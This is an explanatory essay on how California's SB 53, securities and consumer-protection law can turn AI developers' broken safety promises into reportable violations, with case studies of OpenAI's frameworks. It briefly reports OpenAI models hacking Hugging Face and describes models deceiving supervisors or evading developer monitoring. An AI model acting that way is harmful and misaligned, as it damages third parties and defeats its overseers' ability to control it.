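# Turning breaches of voluntary AI safety commitments into legally reportable violations

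## Voluntary safety promises and why reporting a broken one may be unprotected

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about managing AI risk that no law required the developer to make. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many such promises, for example to test new models for dangerous abilities and to publish the results. Employees are usually the first to know when a company breaks one. In the United States, whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and breaking a safety promise is usually not illegal in itself. An employee who reports the breach may therefore have no legal protection against dismissal.

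A legal hook is a law that makes breaching a voluntary safety commitment, or making a false statement about the breach, illegal and therefore reportable as a violation. Three kinds of law can do this: securities-fraud law, consumer-protection law, and statutes on developers' own safety frameworks. The first two are much older than modern AI. The most important of the newer statutes is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. What each kind of law covers depends a good deal on what the developer promised.

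### What developers have promised

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, and to give significant attention to how a model could make biological weapons easier to develop. They also promised to publish a report on the safety tests for each significant new release.

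Both promises covered only public releases of models more powerful overall than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They did not cover models that a company kept for its own staff. The White House described the whole list as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. A company would not develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold. The companies also promised to adhere to these commitments and to be open about how they carried them out, except where that would reveal sensitive commercial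 information. They could change their approach as the science developed, as long as they explained the change publicly. The document contains no penalty and names no inspector. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

The companies' own frameworks are more specific, so a breach is easier to spot. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model meant for external release, as well as some systems that only staff use, if they can act with some independence and represent a substantial advance in capability. Every covered model goes through automated capability tests before deployment, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. For example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create known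 biological or chemical threats. OpenAI then requires safeguards before releasing the model outside the company. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of the testing and the results.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The version effective from July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is much more guarded than the early ones. Anthropic once committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". Anthropic still makes some firm promises. It commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to either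 following the safety measures described there or tracking and reporting any departures from them.

The research organisation GovAI partly defended this retreat in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It judged that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. It also noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting, so insiders are one of the few checks on them.

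Companies also revise their promises. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August after a model called Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattack capability. An employee who suspects a breach has to know which version was in effect when it happened.

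Which document contains the promise also matters. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its obligations under California and EU law, and said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate documents.

### Why breaking a promise is not in itself illegal

Until recently, no American statute, regulation or court-made rule required AI developers to keep their promises about catastrophic risk, so breaking one was not in itself illegal. Contract law seldom makes these promises enforceable, because a contract normally requires a bargain between particular parties, and a policy on a website is addressed to the public.

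In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several small breaches, which remain in the history on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they could have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Missing its own deadline broke no law, and even a much worse lapse would have broken none if only the policy required the test.

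### Employment at will and the three questions

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason or none unless a contract says otherwise. An employee fired for making a safety complaint therefore has no claim unless a law forbids dismissal for that reason. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish employees for "protected disclosures". Whether a report is protected depends on what it says, who receives it and who makes it.

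Developers' own policies promise something similar. Anthropic promises to investigate staff reports of noncompliance with its policy and to protect those who make them from retaliation. OpenAI lets any employee raise a suspected violation of its framework under an internal policy that prohibits retaliation. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, recounts in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that it reviewed OpenAI's internal policy and warned that its protections may be voluntary rather than legally binding. If so, an employee who reports a broken promise is relying on another promise from the same company. They might argue that the policy is part of their employment contract, but they would have to win that argument after losing their job.

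So the employee needs a statute, and under any whistleblower statute a court has to settle three questions.

AI safety complaints most often run into trouble over what the employee reported. The most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies is California's general whistleblower statute, and Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that it covers only reports of violations of law. The statute or rule that the employee says the employer violated is called the predicate law. The employee usually needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that there was a violation, so the law can protect a report even if nobody later proves one. Some other workers do not need to report a violation to be protected. Bullock and Arnold give the examples of federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger and railroad workers who report hazardous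 conditions.

A report can have quite different legal effects depending on whether it goes to a regulator, a manager or a journalist. Even the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal bill that Bullock and Arnold support, would cover disclosures to government officials or within the company but not to the press or watchdog groups.

A whistleblower statute may protect all employees or only some, and it may or may not cover contractors and people who have left the company. Under SB 53, protection depends partly on the employee's job.

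A report has to qualify on all three counts, so someone who reports a well-documented violation to the wrong person can still be unprotected.

### The gap that the "right to warn" signers saw

On June 4, 2024, two weeks after the Seoul summit, thirteen AI company insiders published an open letter about this problem, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). TIME reported that eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, two came from Google DeepMind, and six stayed anonymous.

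OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused. According to AIWI, he put at risk a stake that news outlets estimated at $1.7 to $2 million and that he described as about 85% of his family's net worth. After the press reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI said it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, and it dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers.

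That dealt with all or most of the contracts, but the signers also objected to the law itself. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee released from every non-disparagement clause might therefore still lack protection for reporting those risks.

Their four requests are a little odd in light of this, because a company that agreed to them would be making four more voluntary commitments. They asked companies not to use agreements that forbid criticism over risk; to provide an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body; to support a culture of open criticism; and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI responded by pointing to two existing internal measures, an anonymous hotline for staff and a Safety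 and Security Committee, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*.

A year later, Bullock and Arnold largely agreed with the signers about the law. They imagined a company whose own tests show that users could trick its new model into carrying out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold thought it "at the very least highly uncertain" that this would be illegal, and doubted that an employee fired for telling the government would have any legal recourse.

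They wrote before California enacted SB 53, which has since changed the legal position for large developers. Their case also involves two separate acts. Releasing a dangerous model may well have been lawful, but misrepresenting the test results is a false statement by a business, and American law has rules about such statements that are not specific to AI.

The more direct remedy would be to protect reports even when the employer has broken no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would do this for reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety. According to AIWI, the bill is still moving through Congress. Without such a law, an employee who relies on California's general statute has to find a violation to report.

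### How a legal hook works

A hook supplies that violation in four steps.

1. The developer makes a safety promise in public, for instance in its safety framework.
2. The developer breaks the promise, or misstates whether it has kept it.
3. A law forbids what the developer did. SB 53 can do this directly, since it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and restricts false statements about them. Securities and consumer-protection law generally work through the statement, and forbid misleading investors or customers whatever the subject. The statement usually has to be "material", meaning important enough to affect the decision of the investor, consumer or authority that the law protects.
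4. The employee reports it. The report now concerns a violation of law, so a statute that protects only reports of violations can apply, provided that the recipient and the employee also qualify.

The legal hook gives the employee a predicate law to cite, though the facts they saw are the same with or without it. The weak spot is the first step, the promise itself, because the developer writes it and can make it vague or withdraw it before acting against it.

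### One skipped test and three possible reports

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to test whether each model could help with biological weapons before its own staff use it. The developer skips the test for one model, and staff start using that model. Later, the developer publishes a report stating that it followed the framework. The hypothetical promise resembles OpenAI's promise to test every covered model before deployment, though OpenAI's framework covers only some of the systems that stay inside the company.

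An employee who notices that there is no test result on file could report the danger, which is that people are using a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The public would probably want to know this most, but it is the hardest of the possible reports to protect, because a danger is not in itself a violation of law. The evidence is also poor, because nobody ran the test and so neither the employee nor the developer knows whether the model is dangerous.

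Reporting the broken promise is easier because the employee needs only the text of the framework and the gap in the records, not a view about biology. The report would be accurate even if the model turned out to be harmless. But breaking the promise is illegal only if a law requires the developer to keep the promises in its framework.

The employee could also report the false statement, using internal records that contradict the published report. More laws can apply to a false statement, because misleading the public, customers or investors can be illegal even where skipping the test was not. Each law has its own conditions, such as who relied on the statement, whether it was material to them and, usually for securities fraud, whether the company meant to deceive or was reckless. If the developer had skipped the test and published nothing, the employee might have had no false statement to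 report.

An employee can put all of this into one email. If they write only that the new model frightens them, they have reported a danger but haven't identified a possible violation. Two more sentences, one identifying the missing test and the other the published claim of compliance, would give a lawyer two possible violations.

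## California's duty to follow a published safety framework and not to misstate it

Under SB 53, a developer that skips a promised safety test can break the law even if it makes no false statement about the test. This applies only if the developer is large enough for the law to require it to publish a safety framework, and the promise is in that framework.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, requires each large developer to write its own safety framework and comply with it. A California Senate press release from Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, described it as codifying the voluntary commitments that companies had already made. That slightly overstates the bill's effect, because the state did not turn the Seoul promises or any company's existing policy into law.

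### Which developers the law binds

The law has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, said companies at this scale spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

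A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so a laboratory inside a technology group counts the whole group's revenue. Money raised from investors is not revenue, so a well-funded start-up with a very capable model but few customers stays in the lower tier.

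Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the revenue test. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated September 11, they argued that small firms can build models as risky as those of large ones, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened an expert working group after vetoing Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its report also cautioned against thresholds based on the developer's size. Lawmakers kept the revenue test anyway. The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change these definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

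### What a framework has to contain

A large developer's framework has to describe its approach to ten subjects. Four relate to testing: the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the review of assessments and safeguards before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The framework also has to cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to critical safety incidents, the risks of internal use, and the internal governance meant to ensure these practices are carried out. Finally, it has to describe how the developer draws on outside standards and when it updates the framework.

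"Approaches" is a weak word. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated July 16, contains an earlier version of the bill that required developers to describe their testing procedures and other measures "in specific detail". The enacted version omits that phrase and sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. A developer could probably satisfy the law with a framework so loose that hardly anything would count as a breach.

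The framework is about catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
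- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. A promise about biased hiring advice would therefore probably fall outside the law, even if the developer included it in the same document.

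Developers are allowed to weaken their frameworks. They must review them at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The statute does not expressly require them to publish a change before acting on it, so for up to 30 days a company may consider itself to be following a different version from the one on its website.

They may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator who gets a tip about a redacted passage should therefore be able to find the original.

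### Which duties bind which developers

The duties differ by tier, and the civil penalty reaches only the upper one.

| Violation | Who can commit it | Who can face the civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Not publishing a framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Not complying with one's own framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Not publishing a transparency report with a new model | Every frontier developer; large ones must include risk assessments | Large frontier developers |
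| Misstating catastrophic risk or its management | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
| Misstating compliance with the framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Not reporting a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |

Commentaries often blur the distinction between large frontier developers and other frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation without limiting them to large developers. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, writes that frontier developers have to publish safety frameworks, but omits that this duty applies only to large ones. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) correctly limits the penalties to large developers, since the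 statute's penalty section begins "A large frontier developer that".

So a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under it. The violation can still matter a good deal to an employee, because staff protections depend on whether there was reasonable cause to believe the developer violated the law, not on whether the developer can be fined.

### Skipping the test and staying silent

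Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which let its staff use a model without running the biological-weapons test it had promised, is a large frontier developer. It made the promise in its SB 53 framework, and it publishes nothing about the test.

The developer has still broken the law, because the statute requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and it stopped complying when staff began using the untested model. Nobody has to show that the model was dangerous, that anyone was hurt or that the developer meant to break its promise. The law's good-faith exemption applies only to statements, so it does not protect the developer here.

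The breach also does not have to be serious. The business groups asked lawmakers to focus enforcement on material failures, but the duty to comply has no such limit, and the severity of a violation affects only the size of the penalty. A three-day delay like Anthropic's in 2024 would be a violation today if the deadline were in the company's SB 53 framework, though the penalty would presumably be small.

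The law's disclosure duties probably would not cover this breach. A transparency report is due only when a developer makes a new or substantially modified model available to third parties, and here only staff are using the model. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But this developer made no assessment, so it can argue that it has nothing to summarise. Rather perversely, skipping the test reduces what the company has to disclose. Of the violations in the table, only failure to comply with its own framework clearly fits a company that stays silent.

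SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A company that has written a separate document for SB 53, as OpenAI has, will say only that document counts. An employee could answer that the company's other safety policies fit the definition just as well, but this dispute doesn't arise if the promise is in the SB 53 document itself.

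### When a statement is false enough

If the developer then claims in its published report that it followed the framework, it commits a second violation, which an employee can report separately. SB 53 forbids large developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. It also forbids all frontier developers from making such a statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A false claim to have tested every model for biological risk would violate both bans.

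The statute does not define "materially". The Legislature's findings in SB 53 mention the need to give the government and the public timely and accurate information, so the natural test is whether the statement would change how an official or a member of the public judged the risk. Getting the date of a real test wrong by a week would hardly change that judgment, but claiming a test that never took place very likely would, because readers would think somebody had measured the danger.

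A statement can mislead without being false. If the developer wrote that it had "completed its biological testing for the quarter" after testing three models out of four, each word might be defensible, but most readers would assume that it had tested all four. Complete silence does not break the ban, which covers only statements. The statement does not have to be in a document that SB 53 requires, so a developer can also break the ban in a blog post or a chief executive's interview. The text does not require that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

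The ban does not apply to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely believed that the tests had taken place, but never asked anyone, acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. On its face, the law can therefore punish a merely careless falsehood, which securities-fraud law usually does not. The statute leaves open who has to prove good faith and reasonableness, and that could decide a close case.

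An employee's internal report can affect whether a statement is exempt. Suppose an executive states publicly in March that the company followed its framework, relying on a checklist that a manager had signed. That statement may well be exempt. In April, an employee emails the executive that there is no test result on file. If the executive repeats the statement in June without looking into the employee's report, the exemption becomes very hard to claim.

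A smaller frontier developer has no statutory duty to follow a framework, so skipping the test is not a violation. Falsely claiming afterwards that it ran the test can still be a violation, because the claim concerns its management of catastrophic risk.

### The narrow duty to report incidents

Every frontier developer has to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

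SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and a skipped test is not one of them: unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; and a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition that also includes property damage from unauthorised access to weights.

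Earlier drafts would have required developers to report more. Under the July text, they would have had to report any unauthorised access to the weights, even if it hurt no one, and any loss of control that damaged only property. The July amendments would also have made developers report when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds. Lawmakers had removed these broader requirements by September.

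The narrowing mattered within a year. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Wiener considered this a mistake. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Whether OpenAI broke its own framework is a separate question, since a company can breach its duty to follow its framework without having a reportable incident.

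### What lawmakers changed before the final vote

Wiener told the Assembly committee in September 2025 that he had worked intensively on the bill with stakeholders and the governor's administration, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters. The resulting amendments were printed only days before the hearing. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on September 12 and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on September 29.

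Most of the changes favoured developers. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, added the good-faith exemption, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let developers send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments instead of publishing the assessments.

The committee's September analysis also lists a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is correct but gives the wrong impression of how the penalties changed. The July amendments had set these maximums:

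| Violation under the July amendments | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, and none if the developer fixed a first violation within 30 days of notice |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 |
| Knowing, with such a risk, first time | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, repeated | $10 million |

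Only a developer that knowingly created a serious danger more than once could have faced the $10 million penalty. The enacted law replaced all four tiers with a single cap of $1 million per violation, with the penalty scaled to severity. This lowered the maximum for the worst repeat offenders and raised it for almost everyone else. If the developer in the example knew it was skipping the test and the model posed no material risk, its maximum penalty rose from $100,000 to $1 million. The business groups complained about a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, but the final law has no correction period.

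The duty to comply also became explicit between July and September. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols, and "implement" may already have meant following them. The enacted text adds "comply with" and makes failure to comply a ground for the penalty.

For employees, the most important loss was probably the independent audit. From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own protocol and to identify any parts too unclear to check. That would have put some pressure on developers to write promises specific enough for a breach to be identified, and would have given the state a source of information other than the company and its staff.

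### Enforcement by the Attorney General

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. An employee, a customer or a rival company cannot.

The penalty is small for the companies it applies to. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the revenue a company has to exceed before it can be fined. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01 percent. SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties for developers whose models caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training and up to 30 percent for repeat offences. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the penalty for a first offence would have been up to $10 million.

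The cap applies "per violation", which the statute does not explain. Releasing ten models without a promised test might be ten violations or one continuing failure, so the maximum penalty could differ tenfold. Even ten full penalties would come to only 2 percent of $500 million, so fines alone are unlikely to deter a company that sees a large commercial advantage in skipping a test, though a public finding that it broke the law might be a stronger deterrent.

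The Attorney General also has to find out about the violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their commitments but provides no systematic way to verify compliance. It expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The enacted text supports this, since it contains no audit requirement or inspection programme. Outsiders would see very little evidence that a company had skipped a test, so a tip from staff may be the only realistic way to discover this kind of breach.

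Funding also limits enforcement. According to the Senate analysis, California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, said it could carry out the law only with additional funding. It expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, which two maximum penalties a year would roughly cover.

### How implementation is going

The fullest study of how California is putting SB 53 into practice is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence: companies design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and public bodies check their claims. The study treats some basic choices as undecided, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident information. It concludes that California needs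 to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

How detailed a framework must be matters most for the duty to comply. If the state accepts general descriptions, developers can keep their frameworks vague, and employees will have few clear breaches to report. Gaps in the records would be much easier to identify as violations if the state expected specific tests and deadlines.

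Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but some of them have close ties to it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group whose report lawmakers used as the basis for SB 53, and has since joined Anthropic. Another member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. They know the law unusually well, but they are not disinterested judges of its basic design. They also describe public bodies checking companies' claims, but this is still more of an aim than current practice because lawmakers removed the audits.

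Newsom has since moved back towards outside checks. On September 18, 2026, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. According to Moses, the agencies had until November 16 to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Two newer California laws create a voluntary system of state-credentialed auditors and, from 2029, a register of auditors, but neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

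## When a safety promise counts as broken

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework but has no rules for interpreting one. Someone who suspects a violation has to work out what the developer promised, which version was in effect and what it actually did. In the earlier example, where a developer promised to test its models for biological-weapons risk before staff used them, small changes to the facts lead to quite different results.

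| Situation | Example | Result under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Breached promise | The developer promised to test every model and let staff use one without the test. | A violation, even if the developer believed it had complied. |
| Ambiguous promise | The developer promised to test "major" models and argues that this one is minor. | A violation only if "major" includes this model. |
| Promise amended in time | The developer dropped the promise on March 1, and staff started using the model on March 10. | No breach of the promise, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. |
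| Mistaken statement in good faith | The developer ran the test and reported the result, but a software fault that nobody noticed had spoiled it. | Probably no violation, if it was reasonable to rely on the result. |

Even when a safety promise includes a number, which should make it easier to check, people can disagree about which models it covers. Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes an example from 2025, before SB 53 was in force. In August, Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because this was a coding model.

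### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. That rating means the model might automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the framework required, and so of violating California's SB 53, but OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had not yet published its separate framework for SB 53, so the Preparedness Framework was the obvious document to judge the release by.

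The dispute is about a table in which OpenAI lists several measures for models that reach High in cybersecurity. One is "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who supervise it. The adjacent column describes the risks, and its passage on models that could get around the company's technical controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

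The Midas Project argues that a High rating in cybersecurity alone triggers the safeguards, because the list of measures contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI holds that the autonomy condition in the risk column also applies to the safeguards, so that only a model with both capabilities needs them. It explained this in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions.

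OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The framework generally ties safeguards to the "associated risk", and the misalignment risk in this part of the table depends on autonomy. The heading above the measures also calls them "guidelines". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 revision, says only that High cyber capability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards.

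The critics still have the better argument. The disputed entry begins with the word "Require". The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that demonstrating a lack of autonomy with evidence is one way to meet the requirement, rather than an exemption from it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

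OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also fairly weak. It acknowledged having no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, though it told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result. One outside test supports that result: GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges when the security company Irregular tested it on multi-stage cyber operations. But in the same system card, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which did not work in real time, would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks. If the critics are right about the clause, OpenAI had probably not complied with it.

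An honest misreading would not excuse OpenAI, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers only statements. OpenAI's statements are easier to defend, because the system card as a whole was probably not misleading. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards", which might suggest that all of them were in place, but the later note disclosed its narrower reading.

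It is hard to predict how a court would treat the ambiguity. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework is not a contract, and a judge might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

An employee could learn facts that the Midas Project couldn't. The clause is about internal use, so the important date is when large numbers of staff began using the model, which may well have been before the public release. OpenAI also lets employees request a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. If those records showed that nobody had mentioned the autonomy condition until just before launch, OpenAI's account of what it had always meant would be less convincing.

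The employee also doesn't have to prove that their reading of the table is correct, since reasonable cause to believe there was a violation is usually enough. Several outside readers understood the clause as the Midas Project did, and OpenAI admitted that the wording could give that impression. That should meet the standard, even if a court eventually agreed with OpenAI.

### Clarifying a promise or amending it

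The note in the system card did not amend the framework. OpenAI presented it as a clarification of the existing text and put off revising that text. If OpenAI had added the autonomy condition to the framework before large-scale internal use began, it could lawfully have omitted the safeguards, provided it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither followed the framework nor updated it before the release. A later amendment would cover later models but could not undo an earlier breach.

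In May, OpenAI made a bigger change by naming a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53, while keeping the Preparedness Framework in place. In July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026).

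The disputed safeguard was the same as in February, but its legal status had probably changed. OpenAI could now argue that the Preparedness Framework was a voluntary policy, so breaking it did not violate the duty to comply. An employee could reply that OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", but that is a fairly weak basis for treating every promise in the older document as part of the newer one.

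### The missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The Midas Project made its second accusation, about the new document, in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied.

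Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to assign every model a tier from one to three in each of four categories, with different mitigations for each tier. The actual text is looser. OpenAI defines tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but not for harmful manipulation. It also doesn't attach particular mitigations to particular tiers. The accusation depends mainly on three passages:

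- On analysing risk: "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers".
- On deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable: "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category".
- On reporting: "We also publish details of these assessments in system cards" or similar documents at the model's release.

The Midas Project reads these as a promise to assign each model its tiers and publish them. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that companies can choose their own rules but then have to "follow through". OpenAI answered that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit the law. It had published assessments of these models under the older framework. It could also point out that "where appropriate and practicable" lets it choose whether to use tiers, and that "details"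 need not include every rating.

The second passage is harder for OpenAI to explain away because it has no such qualification. If nobody at OpenAI reviewed the tiers before releasing a model, the company probably broke its framework. If staff did review them but kept the results internal, whether it broke the framework depends on how much OpenAI has to publish. Outsiders know only that the system cards contain no tiers, but an employee might be able to find out whether the assessments exist.

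For cyberattacks, little more than the tier's label may be missing. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, which defines that level in almost the same words that the newer document uses for Tier 3, so anyone who compared the two could work out the tier.

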